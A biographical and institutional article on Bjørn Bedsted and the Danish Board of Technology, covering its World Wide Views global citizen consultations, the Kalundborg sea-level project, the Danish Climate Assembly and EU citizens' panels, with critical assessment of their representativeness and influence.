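# Bjørn Bedsted and citizen participation at the Danish Board of Technology

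## Education, posts and the institution he has worked for

Bjørn Bedsted is a Danish social anthropologist who designs and runs projects that let ordinary citizens take part in decisions about technology, science and the environment. He is International Director of Democracy X, a non-profit foundation in Copenhagen that operated as the Danish Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) until 2024. He is best known as the global coordinator of World Wide Views, a series of consultations in which groups of citizens in many countries discuss and vote on the same questions on the same day. He has also helped design citizens' assemblies, in which people drawn by lot meet several times and write recommendations.

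His field is technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely social effects to inform political decisions. In 2013 EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, issued a set of country reports called the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. Its Danish entry emphasizes opportunities for and impacts on people, the environment and social conditions. Technology assessment at the Board never meant checking whether a device works. An assessment could end without a recommendation, as long as it clarified where people agreed and disagreed and what the options were.

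Participatory technology assessment brings citizens or affected groups into the work alongside experts. The Board defended this on practical grounds, arguing that users, consumers and lay people also have expertise because they bring knowledge and values that academics may lack. The usual method is deliberation, in which participants receive information and hear each other's reasons before forming a judgement, unlike respondents to an ordinary opinion poll.

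### From public board to private foundation

Denmark set up the first board in 1986 as a temporary statutory body. In June 1995, eight years before Bedsted took his degree, an act replaced it with an independent institution. The full text of the act is annexed to the bill that later repealed it, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (Folketinget, the Danish parliament, 2012). The Board had to follow technological developments, assess their consequences for society and the individual citizen, and report to politicians and the public to encourage popular debate. It could choose its own methods, but the act emphasized those that directly involve individual members of the population.

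The Board's governors decided what it worked on, though the government and the Folketing could suggest topics. No member of parliament could be a governor. The staff developed their own methods, including the consensus conference, in which a panel of lay people questions experts and writes a joint statement. In 2010 the International Association for Public Participation gave the Board its Jim Creighton Award for an "enduring and significant contribution" to the practice of public participation, as quoted in the Danish Board of Technology's *About us*.

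A year later the Board lost its funding. On 15 November 2011 all the parties in the Folketing agreed to add DKK 300 million to the national research reserve, and they funded a small part of the increase by ending the Board's grant, which was DKK 10.5 million that year. The bill presents the closure as a reallocation of money to research and contains no criticism of the Board's work. The EPTA country report also gives a political explanation: a decade of hardening division between left and right had reduced dialogue in parliament and, with it, the demand for independent assessments, and requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen markedly in five years.

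The news alarmed colleagues abroad. *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011), a notice from Vetenskap & Allmänhet, a Swedish association for dialogue between researchers and the public, described the Board as a pioneer of democratic science. *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology* is a letter to the president of the Folketing from the chairwoman of the German Bundestag's committee on technology assessment. She warned that Denmark could cut itself off from a field that was growing into a global network.

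The minister for research, Morten Østergaard, went ahead with the closure, but he wrote to a parliamentary committee on 2 March 2012 that the ministry was seeking a new, private arrangement to keep the staff's skills in use (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, *Svar på L 79*, 2012). The repeal (Lovtidende, *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, 2012) came into force on 20 June 2012, and a private foundation took over the Board's activities the same day.

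The foundation kept the name but had to earn its income project by project, from clients such as municipalities, government agencies and the European Commission. It expected a turnover of about DKK 9 million. Its managers now regarded international work as one of its main activities and said it had begun with World Wide Views. The link to the Folketing weakened. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, the organisation was previously a full member of the parliamentary network but has been an associated member since 2017.

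In 2023 the foundation bought and merged with DeltagerDanmark ("ParticipationDenmark"), an organisation that ran partnerships with Danish municipalities on energy and climate-friendly living. The sociologist Rune Baastrup, who co-founded DeltagerDanmark in 2016, became director of the combined body. The Danish Board of Technology promised a staff of 65 when it announced the deal in *Merger of organisations*. The organisation later described itself in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *DEMOCRACY X* as having about 50 specialists. It took its new name in 2024.

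### Degree and posts

Bedsted completed a Danish master's degree (cand.mag.) in ethnography and social anthropology in 2003, according to the Danish Board of Technology's Danish staff profile, *Bjørn Bedsted*. The profile does not name the university, and none of his public biographies gives the year he joined the Board.

Two biographies in use in 2026 (the European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist* and *Bjørn Bedsted* from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University) credit him with 25 years of experience in participatory technology assessment and related work. That would mean he started around 2001, two years before his degree. He may have worked in the field as a student, or the figure may be rounded; neither biography gives a starting year or an employer for that period. His own publication list begins in 2007, with a project that had started in May 2006.

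Bedsted was then a project manager. *Policy options for the improvement of the European patent system* (2007), by Cowan, Van der Eijk and colleagues, gives him this title, as does WWViews' *Press information*, the media page for the 2009 round of World Wide Views. It is unclear when he became Deputy Director.

The director through these years was Lars Klüver, a biologist by training. He was already director when he gave a presentation in Japan (Klüver, 2004), and he still held the post in 2013. He later became senior advisor, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Lars Klüver*, and Bedsted became Acting Director. The date of that change is also missing, but the profile that introduces Bedsted as Acting Director mentions his recent work on the Conference on the Future of Europe and the Global Assembly, which suggests that it was written, and that he held the post, in about 2022.

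The Danish Board of Technology's English-language profile, *Bjørn Bedsted*, calls him International Director in the heading and Acting Director in the paragraph underneath. The paragraph is out of date. The merger announcement, published before the deal closed in early 2023, already describes him as the former Acting Director and has him continuing as Deputy Director under Baastrup. The word "continuing" suggests, though only weakly, that he was deputy before he stood in as director. Klüver's profile is also inconsistent, with a line about his new job added below text that still calls him director.

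Bedsted became International Director, his current post, at some point after the merger. The programme for ASU's April 2026 discussion *Democratizing Climate Governance* lists him in that role and as a former Deputy Director of the Board. No public source gives a more precise date for the appointment.

### Three early projects

The patent study was a technology assessment carried out by experts, without a panel of lay citizens. STOA, the European Parliament's panel for commissioning such assessments, wanted to know how well the European patent system was serving social and economic welfare and how to improve it. Bedsted managed the project for a working group of lawyers and economists that included a senior official of the European Patent Office. The members were unpaid and met five times between May 2006 and May 2007. In November 2006 they discussed their questions at a workshop at the Parliament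 with twelve invited speakers, including people from IBM, Novo Nordisk and Greenpeace. Four outside experts then reviewed the draft.

The group worried most about patent quality. The European Patent Office granted 41,607 patents in 1995 and 59,992 in 2003, a rise of 44 per cent, and its examiners had gone on strike over workload. Yet the share of applications that succeeded had fallen only from around 70 to around 65 per cent. Cowan and colleagues suspected that hurried examiners were approving weak patents, but they admitted that this was hard to document, and they had done no new research.

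The group proposed six sets of measures. One was to write the economic purpose of patents into the preamble of the European Patent Convention. Another was to place stricter demands on applicants, for instance by charging higher fees for long and complicated filings and giving outsiders a larger role in pointing out that an invention is not new. The governance proposals, which come closest to Bedsted's later work, were a standing committee on patents in the European Parliament, an independent advisory body beside it that involved consumer groups, and wider consultation by the patent office, which at the time listened mostly to patent users and practitioners. The group assumed that patents had so far helped innovation, so it never discussed whether Europe should have a patent system at all. The study led STOA to launch a follow-up project in 2009 on how Europe governs its patents.

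In 2007, the same year as the patent report, Bedsted edited *Enablers of Science-Society Dialogue*. It came out of ForSociety, a European project to coordinate the national foresight programmes (organised studies of possible futures) of 15 countries. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, one of ForSociety's aims was to give all relevant stakeholder groups a larger part in decisions. Mikko Rask had written a 2006 working paper with the same title as the report, and he later co-edited two books on global citizen participation to which Bedsted contributed chapters. Bedsted and two colleagues later cited the 2007 report for a principle that guided their practice, that organisers should define "stakeholder" broadly for both practical and principled reasons.

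Kalundborg is a municipality of almost 50,000 people on the west coast of Zealand. Farmland, protected meadows and about 3,000 summer cottages lie south of the main town, and rising seas threaten the low-lying parts. Between 2009 and early 2012, the municipality and the Danish Board of Technology involved residents in planning for sea-level rise, as the Danish part of an EU-funded project. The Board's *BaltCICA* describes the project as a collaboration with 23 partners in eight countries around the Baltic.

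The organisers started with a two-day scenario workshop in the autumn of 2009. Farmers, environmental groups, homeowners and other local stakeholders looked at how flooding might develop and came up with a handful of very different proposals for responding to it. *Influence of citizens and stakeholders in shaping adaptation policy* (Gram, Bedsted and Clemmensen, 2016) found that current interests dominated these proposals, and that some of the measures simply protected existing land use. So the organisers put the choices to a larger group with less at stake.

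This was the citizens' summit of 5 March 2011. Participedia's *Citizen Summit on Climate Change*, an entry in an online catalogue of participation projects, describes how it worked. The organisers invited 7,000 residents at random and picked 500 of those who said yes, of whom 350 took part. Everyone received a 32-page booklet beforehand on the advantages and drawbacks of each option, but not the 19 questions, so that nobody would settle on a vote before talking to others. On the day they sat at tables of five to seven with a moderator, heard a short talk on each theme, discussed it for between 35 and 75 minutes, and voted anonymously. The entry infers from the group's size that it was probably representative, but size alone cannot establish that. Only one in twenty of those invited took part, and people who give up a day to talk about flooding may well care more about it than their neighbours.

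The participants wanted the municipality to name the areas it would eventually abandon, so that owners would know whether to keep investing in their houses. This was highly contentious because Danish pensioners may, under certain conditions, live in their summer cottages all year round, and a cottage in a condemned area is almost impossible to sell. The adaptation plan that reached the council in spring 2014 still identifies such areas, along with farmland that could hold floodwater. Officials and politicians told Gram and colleagues that they would never have designated the cottage areas if the residents had not done so first.

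That is good evidence of influence, because the plan contains something politicians had strong reason to avoid. The rest of the evaluation needs more caution, since the Board was judging its own project. In focus groups, people who had taken part gave the plan an average of 7 out of 10 for how fairly it reflected what they had said. Gram and colleagues attribute the result to timing and to politicians' involvement. Residents gave their views before anyone drafted the plan, whereas Danish municipalities normally hold a hearing on a finished proposal. Members of the responsible council committee helped frame the questions and were invited to moderate tables at the summit.

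Citizens influenced the plan but not decisions about money. The plan has no firm timetable, and the council left the national government to work out who would pay to turn a cottage district into wetland. "The municipality is evasive," one house owner said. When officials chose which places to protect first, they valued potential flood damage only by property prices, so a few large houses could count as much as a crowded street of small ones. The process was also expensive, and local politicians and the head of the technical administration agreed that Kalundborg would never have attempted it without the European grant.

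## How the World Wide Views consultations worked and what they found

World Wide Views applied a format similar to Kalundborg's to UN negotiations. In Kalundborg, the councillors who would act on the votes lived in the same municipality as the residents who cast them, whereas UN decision-makers are far away and ordinary citizens have no obvious way to reach them. The Danish Board of Technology came up with the idea in late 2007 and chose to try it first at COP15, the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009.

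Bedsted and Klüver (2009) argued in *World Wide Views on Global Warming* that as markets, technologies and environmental problems become global, so does policymaking, and citizens end up further from the people who decide. They called this a "democratic gap". Scientists, politicians and powerful interest groups had dominated the climate debate, and Bedsted and Klüver thought it only fair to consult the people who would have to live with the outcome. They also expected people to accept costly changes to their houses and habits more readily if somebody had listened to them first, but gave no evidence for this.

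Klüver initiated the project and served as its president, and Bedsted coordinated it. National partners (universities, NGOs, public councils and parliamentary technology assessment bodies) ran the meetings. Most covered their own costs. Sponsors helped some partners, mainly in developing countries, but several organisations that wanted to join could not afford to.

### The 2009 round, step by step

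The first partners settled the design at a workshop in early 2008. The method had to be cheap and simple enough for any country to use, whatever its income or level of education. The questions had to matter to negotiators and national governments, and the results had to be comparable between countries. Participants needed balanced information, time to discuss it before voting, and a chance to make recommendations in their own words. These aims conflict to some extent, and much of the later criticism concerns that conflict. Comparing countries requires asking the same fixed questions everywhere, but people who discuss a subject for a day may well want to change the question.

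Most of the project managers came to Copenhagen for training in March 2009. Over the summer, each team recruited about 100 people who reflected the local mix of age, gender, occupation, education, and urban or rural residence. Climate experts and stakeholders were not eligible. Einsiedel (2013), in *Communities of fate and the challenges of international public participation*, describes recruitment in Canada, where she directed the project. Her team bought a list of 5,000 names that matched the census, drew 3,000 at random and wrote to them. About 300 were interested, and the team chose 90 of them to fit the census profile. It reserved ten more places for Aboriginal participants.

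The participants' 40-page booklet covered the issues at COP15 and the science of climate change, drawing on the latest assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Four short videos repeated the main points for anyone who had not read it. The partners developed the questions and the booklet together, an international scientific board checked them, and focus groups in different parts of the world tested them.

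On 26 September 2009, about 4,000 people took part in 44 meetings in 38 countries. The first meeting began at nine in the morning in Australia, and the last ended 36 hours later in California. Participants sat at tables of five to eight with a trained moderator. The four sessions covered climate change and its consequences, the long-term goal and its urgency, greenhouse gas emissions, and the economics of technology and adaptation. In each session, participants watched a video, talked, and then voted anonymously on two to four multiple-choice questions, twelve in all. Staff counted the votes and immediately posted them on a website where anyone could compare countries. At the end, each table wrote one recommendation to the negotiators, and everyone at the meeting voted on which ones mattered most.

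### From the votes to nine recommendations

Ninety-one per cent of participants said it was urgent to make a deal at COP15, and 88 per cent wanted to keep warming to 2 degrees Celsius or less above pre-industrial levels. Eighty-nine per cent wanted industrialised countries to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent by 2020. Seventy-six per cent wanted actual cuts from fast-growing economies such as China, India and Brazil, a demand that went well beyond anything in the negotiations. Most participants also supported a global fund to help developing countries (87 per cent) and significant punishments for countries that broke their commitments (83 per cent).

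China was the main exception. Only 51 per cent of participants there thought a deal at COP15 was urgent, and 29 per cent had no opinion or would not answer.

Bedsted, Klüver and a group of national partners, with help from an expert workshop, then used the votes and written recommendations to draft nine policy recommendations. Under each, they listed the relevant results as "observations" and their own interpretations as "assessments".

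Seven of the nine rest on votes:

- make a deal at COP15
- keep warming below 2 degrees
- cut industrialised countries' emissions by 25 to 40 per cent or more by 2020
- cut emissions in fast-growing economies by 2020 as well
- limit emissions in low-income countries
- give priority to an international financial mechanism
- punish countries that do not comply.

The other two, to make technology available to everyone and to strengthen or supplement international institutions, come from what the participants wrote themselves. None of the twelve questions dealt directly with technology.

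The drafting was selective. *World Wide Views on Climate and Energy* (Bedsted, Mathieu and Leyrit, 2015) notes that nearly 40 per cent of the written recommendations in 2009 were about helping citizens reduce their own carbon footprint. Only about a third called for new international institutions. Yet institutions got their own heading, while citizens' efforts got a few lines in the introduction, so the nine headings left out one of the participants' most common recommendations. This is probably because the intended readers were climate negotiators, who can set up a fund more easily than they can change how people shop.

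Bedsted and Klüver also claimed more than the procedure could support. They wrote that participants "mandate" their politicians to act, although 4,000 people who accepted an invitation cannot give anyone a mandate. They suggested that people want tougher climate policies the more they learn, but participants voted only after the video and the discussion, so there was no earlier vote for comparison.

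### Biodiversity in 2012

Chhetri, Ghimire and colleagues (2020) point out in *Global citizen deliberation* that the first round had no official connection to the UN summit. The second round did have an official connection. According to World Wide Views on Biodiversity's *What is WWViews on Biodiversity?*, the Danish environment ministry initiated the project, and the secretariat of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity sat on its steering group. A Japanese fund sponsored partners from developing countries.

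About 3,000 people in 25 countries took part on 15 September 2012. Nineteen of the countries were in the developing world, according to a news report, *World citizens worry about biodiversity loss*. The French Green party (EELV) lists the day's three themes in its note on the results, *Débat citoyen mondial sur la biodiversité du 15/09/12* (2012): biodiversity on land, biodiversity at sea, and the sharing of benefits and responsibilities.

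Three in four participants said they were "very concerned" about the loss of biodiversity, and over 90 per cent supported a legal framework to create more protected areas in international waters. According to a summary by the research institute IISD, participants also wanted governments to phase out subsidies that lead to overfishing, and all countries to help pay for protecting biodiversity in developing countries. In *Report released at the UN Convention* (2012), the American partner network ECAST stressed how similar the answers were across countries, continents and age groups.

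The coordinators took the results to COP11, the biodiversity conference in Hyderabad that October, and presented them at two side events. The conference then adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP 11 Decision XI/2*, in which governments encourage support for "communication initiatives, such as the World Wide Views on Biodiversity". World Wide Views on Biodiversity's *The Project*, a page on the organisers' site, presents this as a breakthrough and credits the close cooperation between the Danish ministry, the UN secretariat and the Board. Few citizen consultations get such an endorsement of their method from a UN conference. But the paragraph in the decision treats the project as a way of communicating about biodiversity and does not mention how the participants voted. Denmark, whose ministry had initiated the project, was also one of the governments taking part in the conference.

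### Climate and energy in 2015

The third round, on 6 June 2015, was about three times as large, with 97 meetings in 76 countries. This time the Board shared the coordination with two French bodies, the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP) and Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs citizen participation projects. Their heads, Christian Leyrit and Yves Mathieu, were co-coordinators and edited the results report with Bedsted, who by then led the Board's international work. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) was another co-initiator.

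The round was large largely because of the French government, which was preparing to host COP21 in Paris that December. It paid for meetings in 61 countries and used its embassies to find local organisers. This solved the money problem of 2009, but a government with a strong interest in a successful summit was now paying for most of the consultation. The French environment minister and the head of the UN climate secretariat welcomed participants at every meeting by video.

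Bedsted and colleagues give the number of participants as 10,000 in the title of their report and 9,378 in its annex. The annex figure works out to about 97 per meeting, which does not match the average of 89 they give elsewhere.

Nearly all participants (97 per cent) wanted the Paris agreement to include a goal of zero emissions by the end of the century, and about two-thirds wanted that goal to be legally binding on every country. Seventy-nine per cent wanted their own country to cut emissions even if many others did not, and 92 per cent wanted governments to update their commitments every five years. Participants agreed less about fossil fuels. Forty-five per cent wanted to stop all exploration for new reserves, while 23 per cent wanted to let it continue. Two-thirds saw climate measures mostly as an opportunity to improve their quality of life, which Bedsted and colleagues found somewhat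 surprising because the media and policymakers had often presented the measures as a burden.

Some answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Eighty-eight per cent of participants supported some kind of carbon tax when asked about carbon taxes, but only 21 per cent chose carbon pricing when they could pick two approaches from a list. From that list, most preferred subsidies for renewable energy or support for new technology.

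The "world" figures are also averages of countries, so 100 people in Saint Lucia counted for as much as 100 people in India.

Bedsted and colleagues also reported that public concern about climate change had grown, with 78 per cent of participants "very concerned", up from 62 per cent in 2009. But the two groups of participants came from different sets of countries. French funding had brought in many developing countries, and participants from developing countries were about ten percentage points more concerned than those from developed ones. The change in participating countries alone could explain part of the rise.

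The coordinators had adjusted the method after evaluations of the first two rounds:

- Where figures existed, they asked partners to take account of membership of environmental organisations when selecting participants, so that people already worried about the climate would not fill the room.
- Partners could add a session on national issues.
- Training expanded to four seminars, two of them in Guadeloupe and Réunion, and eight online sessions.
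- Anyone could download the raw data.

The day also became more like a survey. Participants voted on 29 questions about climate and energy instead of 12, plus five that evaluated the event. Writing recommendations, which every meeting had done in 2009, became optional, and the design criteria no longer included combining votes with participants' own words.

### Whom the participants represented

Most published research concerns the 2009 round. *Policy Report*, a page on the World Wide Views on Global Warming site, recommends a book about that round, *Citizen Participation in Global Environmental Governance*, edited by Richard Worthington, Mikko Rask and Minna Lammi. Many of the evaluators were insiders, so their criticism is more telling than their praise. Einsiedel ran the Canadian project, and Chhetri works at Arizona State University, which organised one of the American meetings in 2015.

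Bedsted and Klüver acknowledged in 2009 that many countries had too few participants with little education, that some meetings fell well short of 100 people, and that some partners had recruited from a small area to save money. Einsiedel and her colleagues learned more about the causes by interviewing twelve project managers from other countries, nine of them in the developing world. Seven of those nine described serious shortages of money, whose effects included too few poor and minority participants, badly trained moderators and little use of the booklet.

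Even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and these samples were not random, because people had to volunteer and organisers then chose among them. The choice of place or participants could make a large difference to the results. In India in 2009, three in ten participants in Delhi were "very concerned" about climate change, compared with 83 per cent in Bangalore.

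The organisers reply that they never promised a representative sample. Klüver had argued as early as 1995, in a passage cited by Chhetri and colleagues, that the Board could not guarantee a statistically representative panel and did not aim for one, because a deliberately mixed group offers perspectives that a representative sample might miss. This is a good defence of a consensus conference, which produces a set of arguments, but it works less well for World Wide Views, which mainly produced percentages. Bedsted and Klüver said the samples were large and diverse enough to give "a sense of general trends", which is reasonable for majorities of 90 per cent but doubtful for small differences between countries. A UNFCCC news item, which the Bonn Sustainability Portal carries under the title *UNFCCC*, omitted this caution and described the 2015 participants as demographically representative of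 their countries.

The claim of worldwide agreement also needs qualifying. Bedsted and colleagues calculated that participants from developed and developing countries differed by an average of only 4.2 percentage points in 2015. Chhetri and colleagues analysed the same data statistically and found that country and country group were more closely associated with people's answers than any other variable. Both findings can be true, because large differences within each group cancel out in its average. For instance, 72 per cent of Canadian participants supported stopping all fossil fuel exploration, compared with only 19 per cent of Russians, although both countries count as developed.

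### Who set the questions

In 2009 the Canadian team asked to add national information to the booklet and to hold a session on Canadian policy. The Board insisted on the common procedure, so the Canadians ran their session after the official programme ended. Half of the project managers Einsiedel interviewed objected to the strict uniformity. One said that local moderators felt they "were being put in a foreign strait-jacket", and another said that nobody in a country with a strong oral culture would read 40 pages. Over half of the Canadian participants did not feel completely prepared to answer the questions.

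Gwendolyn Blue and Jennifer Medlock raised a more fundamental objection in *Science as Culture* in 2014. As Chhetri and colleagues summarise it, World Wide Views made citizens passive recipients of the dominant scientific view, with no part in creating or contesting the terms of the debate. On this reading, countries agreed so closely partly because participants everywhere received the same booklet and chose from the same short list of answers.

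The Board replied that results would be comparable only if every country followed the same procedure, and that policymakers needed clear answers to questions they were negotiating. This is true, but it means that the negotiators' agenda came first. In 2009 participants had some room to go beyond that agenda in their written recommendations, and many of their proposals for new institutions appeared in neither the booklet nor the questions. In 2015 industry groups and civil society representatives helped choose the questions, and focus groups in Japan, the United States, France and Uganda tested them. This gave more people a say in the drafting, but most participants still could not give an answer that was not on the list.

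### Influence on the negotiations

The Copenhagen summit ended in an accord that was not legally binding, with pledges too weak to meet its own 2-degree goal. Riedy and Herriman, who organised the Australian meeting, blamed the consultation's lack of influence partly on timing in *Deliberative Mini-publics and the Global Deliberative System* (2011). They concluded that the project's organisers had not understood well enough how governments prepare for a summit and should have approached them earlier. Two months before COP15, many countries had already settled their positions, and their negotiators had little freedom to depart from them. Einsiedel also thought the consultation came too late, but doubted that any citizens' vote could have overcome the divisions between blocs of countries.

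The biodiversity round left even less time, about three weeks before the conference opened. In 2015 the coordinators allowed almost six months. They presented the results at the UN climate talks in Bonn that June and planned further presentations at the French National Assembly and at COP21.

The Paris Agreement requires countries to renew their pledges every five years, as participants had wanted. But Bedsted and colleagues described the votes as support for features that negotiators were already discussing, so the text might well have been the same without the votes. Eighty-three per cent of participants expected the results to play a meaningful part in the decisions at COP21.

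The clearest effects were in some of the countries that held meetings. One project manager told Einsiedel that the consultation offered a means of accountability that did not exist at national level. Organisers in Uruguay and Saint Lucia later applied what they had learned to consultations on their own countries' energy policies.

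## Citizens' assemblies in Denmark, the European Union and worldwide

World Wide Views participants met for one day and answered questions that other people had written. Members of a citizens' assembly meet several times, question experts, and write recommendations in their own words. Organisers choose the members by lot, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. Members can go beyond the organisers' question more easily than World Wide Views participants could, but the results of different assemblies are hard to compare.

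World Wide Views also kept nationalities apart. In 2011 the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues instead proposed a single global assembly where people from many countries would discuss issues together. *The Global Climate Assembly* (De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) summarises their reasoning. An elected world parliament would meet resistance from the United States, which would not accept a challenge to its own institutions, and from China, which has no history of competitive national elections. Its members would also be too remote from their voters to be accountable to them. Choosing members by lot avoids elections, and Dryzek and colleagues expected these members to be less bound by national interests.

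Bedsted had coordinated the best-known example of the parallel model. From about 2020 he also worked on citizens' assemblies, first in Denmark and then with participants of different nationalities.

### The Danish Climate Assembly

Denmark's first national citizens' assembly came out of the political agreement behind its Climate Act, which commits the country to cutting emissions by 70 per cent by 2030. The Danish Board of Technology wrote the concept in late 2019, then planned and ran the meetings with the climate ministry, according to its *Citizen Assembly on the climate area*. Bedsted's staff profile says only that he was "involved in the design and implementation". The lead facilitators were Lars Klüver and Kathrine Collin Hagan.

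The organisers invited 99 randomly selected citizens in August 2020, and 82 took part in the first gatherings. The members were due to meet in person over three weekends, but because of the pandemic they met online over two weekends and six evenings. They finished their first phase in March 2021. A second phase ran from September 2021 to April 2022.

Hagan explained the method in *The Danish approach*, an interview published by the Dutch debating centre Pakhuis de Zwijger. The members started with 100 topics and narrowed them to 19. Groups of five or six then drafted recommendations on each topic. Each group had to reach consensus, a rule borrowed from the Board's consensus conferences, before the whole assembly voted. One of the topics was climate and health, which Hagan thought the usual political framing would have left out.

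The organisers did not ask about attitudes to climate change when they selected members. Hagan trusted random selection to produce a mix of beliefs. That works only if the people who decline or drop out hold similar views to those who stay. The coordinators of World Wide Views had worried enough about this in 2015 to ask about membership of environmental organisations.

The first phase produced 119 recommendations. In November 2021 the climate ministry listed 41 of them, about a third, as wholly or partly met (Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet, *Helt eller delvist imødekommet anbefalinger fra Borgertinget på klimaområdet*, 2021). It left others out because they were aimed at municipalities, pension funds and other bodies outside central government. In a covering answer to parliament, the climate minister explained that the list includes policies adopted before the recommendations came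 out (Jørgensen, 2021).

Some of the entries are hard to credit to the assembly. The members wanted car taxes to depend on how much a car pollutes, and the ministry counted this as met by a road transport deal of December 2020, about three months before the assembly reported. The members also wanted the government to publish figures on quality of life and natural resources every year alongside the finance bill. The ministry listed this too, noting that Denmark's statistics office publishes annual green accounts and includes a question about quality of life in a survey every six years. The list is better evidence that the assembly and the government agreed on many things than that the assembly changed anything.

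Researchers at the University of Copenhagen observed the meetings, obtained official documents, and interviewed people at the Board, in the ministries and in parliament. Their memo, *Kobling og civilsamfund i Danmarks nationale klimaborgerting* (2023), concludes that the assembly's mandate was weak in practice. In the first phase, nobody had to respond to the recommendations, but the mandate for the second phase required the minister and the parliamentary climate committee to respond to the ministries' evaluation of the recommendations.

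The pandemic caused part of the trouble by delaying the assembly, whereas several of the government's climate partnerships had reported before the country shut down. The researchers also blame the way the assembly was organised. The secretariat was inside the climate ministry, and its division of work with the Board was unclear. Those involved took the assembly's independence to mean that it should have little contact with politicians and officials while it worked. The researchers think the link with politicians weakened further when the Board took on more responsibility in the second phase, because the Board could not easily tell which subjects parliament would find useful.

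Scotland held a climate assembly of similar size at about the same time and handled this better. Its government had to reply within six months. An independent secretariat met the climate ministry's team every week and invited officials from other ministries to follow the discussions. Afterwards, assembly members met the party leaders and the climate minister. They also met the parliament's climate committee twice, and the committee then demanded fuller answers from the government. The only one of these extra steps taken in Denmark was a meeting with the parliamentary committee.

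The Board had involved politicians more closely in Kalundborg, where councillors helped frame the questions and could moderate tables. Members of the Folketing told the Copenhagen researchers that they found the national process disconnected from their work. Several later municipal assemblies in Denmark built closer links with politicians, so the researchers think the problem was how the national process was carried out rather than the format.

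Few Danes heard about the assembly. Between February 2019 and February 2022, Danish media published 81 articles that mentioned it and 1,131 that mentioned the climate partnerships. The assembly held no meetings open to the public and left publicity to the ministry's ordinary press office. Hagan said the Board would have tried to get more coverage if it had been in charge of publicity.

### Mixed nationalities in the European Union

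The Conference on the Future of Europe was a consultation run jointly by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. According to the conference's *The European Citizens' Panels*, 800 randomly selected citizens took part in four panels, each of which held three sessions. Members deliberated with people from other countries.

The Danish Board of Technology's *Conference on the Future of Europe* describes the Board as one of several partners in the planning, but the Board's later merger announcement says only that it "designed and implemented" the assemblies. Bedsted's profile again says that he was involved but doesn't give his role.

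Technopolis Group's *Study on the Citizens Panels* (2024) judged the recruitment largely successful. The organisers contacted people at random and filled each panel to meet targets for country, age, gender, education, employment, and urban or rural residence. Despite the pandemic, the panels delivered their recommendations to the Conference's plenary on time. The Conference ended on 9 May 2022, and a year later the European Policy Centre's *EU level citizens participation needs wider institutional support* (2023) found little follow-up to the recommendations.

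The main exception was the Commission's decision to hold more panels. The first three met between December 2022 and April 2023 and dealt with food waste, virtual worlds and learning mobility (studying or training in another country). The Danish Board of Technology's *EU Citizens’ Panels* confirms that the Board worked on all three in a consortium with Missions Publiques, the German firm ifok and other partners. The consortium designed the method, prepared information material with a committee of experts, arranged interpretation, moderated the plenaries and facilitated the small groups. Bedsted was the Board's deputy director for at least part of this time, but his role in the work is unclear.

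The panel on virtual worlds is the closest of these projects to technology assessment. Virtual worlds are online environments that use virtual or augmented reality. The Commission wanted citizens' views before it settled its strategy on these environments. Each panel was meant to have 150 members, and 140 took part in this one, according to a European Commission factsheet (2023). They met over three weekends between February and April 2023, two in Brussels and one online. The Commission assumed that virtual worlds would develop and asked the members how this could happen in a desirable and fair way.

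The members wrote 23 recommendations. The European Commission's *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action* says these "directly inspired" its strategy, and lists related measures such as a digital identity wallet, a study of technical standards, and research on health and well-being.

Petit and Oleart (2026) interpret the same match between recommendations and policy very differently in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They observed this panel and another on artificial intelligence, which the Belgian presidency of the Council organised in 2024. They argue that the design of both panels steered citizens towards existing policy, especially investment in new technology and partnerships with private companies, and that the panels then helped to build support for it. They call this "citizenwashing". For the virtual worlds panel, the criticism applies to the Board as well as the Commission, since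 the Board helped design that panel.

The Commission and its critics agree that the recommendations resemble the policy, so the resemblance does not show which of them is right. Better evidence would be a measure that the Commission had not wanted but adopted because of the panel. Kalundborg's plan to give up some cottage areas was a measure of that kind, and none of the examples on the Commission's list is as awkward for the Commission.

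The Commission has kept using the format. DemocracyNext's *Does Multilingualism in Citizens Assemblies Work* describes a panel on fairness between generations that met in Brussels in late 2025.

### A global assembly on genome editing

In September 2020 Bedsted and 24 co-authors called in *Science* for a global citizens' assembly on genome editing, the use of technology to alter the DNA of people, animals or plants. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues, 2020) raises the problem that people who want to do something illegal in one country can look for another with weaker rules.

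They proposed an assembly of at least 100 people from around the world, chosen by stratified random sampling and meeting for a week or more. Some could come from national forums on the same subject, so they would already know something about it. The members would hear experts and advocates, talk in small groups with facilitators and then in plenary, and write a report. They might first ask whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing. If they agreed that there should, they would work out the principles, for instance how to divide scarce resources between treatments for a few rich people and treatments for many poor ones.

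The report would have no legal force. Dryzek and colleagues called it "a first draft of informed global public opinion" and hoped that bodies such as the World Health Organization would take it up. Their case for it rested on three claims:

- Global decisions need some source of legitimacy, and no elected body can provide one.
- Scientists know the technology but have no special authority over public values.
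- Lay people without a stake in the outcome can weigh arguments more fairly than campaigners or politicians.

The third claim is the most open to dispute because it draws on experience with national forums, and nobody had yet tried a global one. The authors also conceded that an assembly could capture opinion at only one stage of the science, and suggested calling new ones periodically.

Bedsted put his name to the article, which implicitly criticises World Wide Views, his own best-known project. The article notes that participants there deliberated only with people from their own country. It also says that citizens normally need at least two or three days to learn, reflect and settle their preferences, while World Wide Views allowed one.

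He represented the Board in the project. "Citizens are both rational and emotional, just like scientists and politicians," he told Palmgren (2020) in *Genome editing must be democratised, say leading scientists and practitioners*. He thought citizens might judge some questions better than scientists or politicians, because scientists have research priorities to defend and politicians lack time. He said he did not know whether people from different cultures would share the same concerns about genome editing, and that this was why the assembly mattered.

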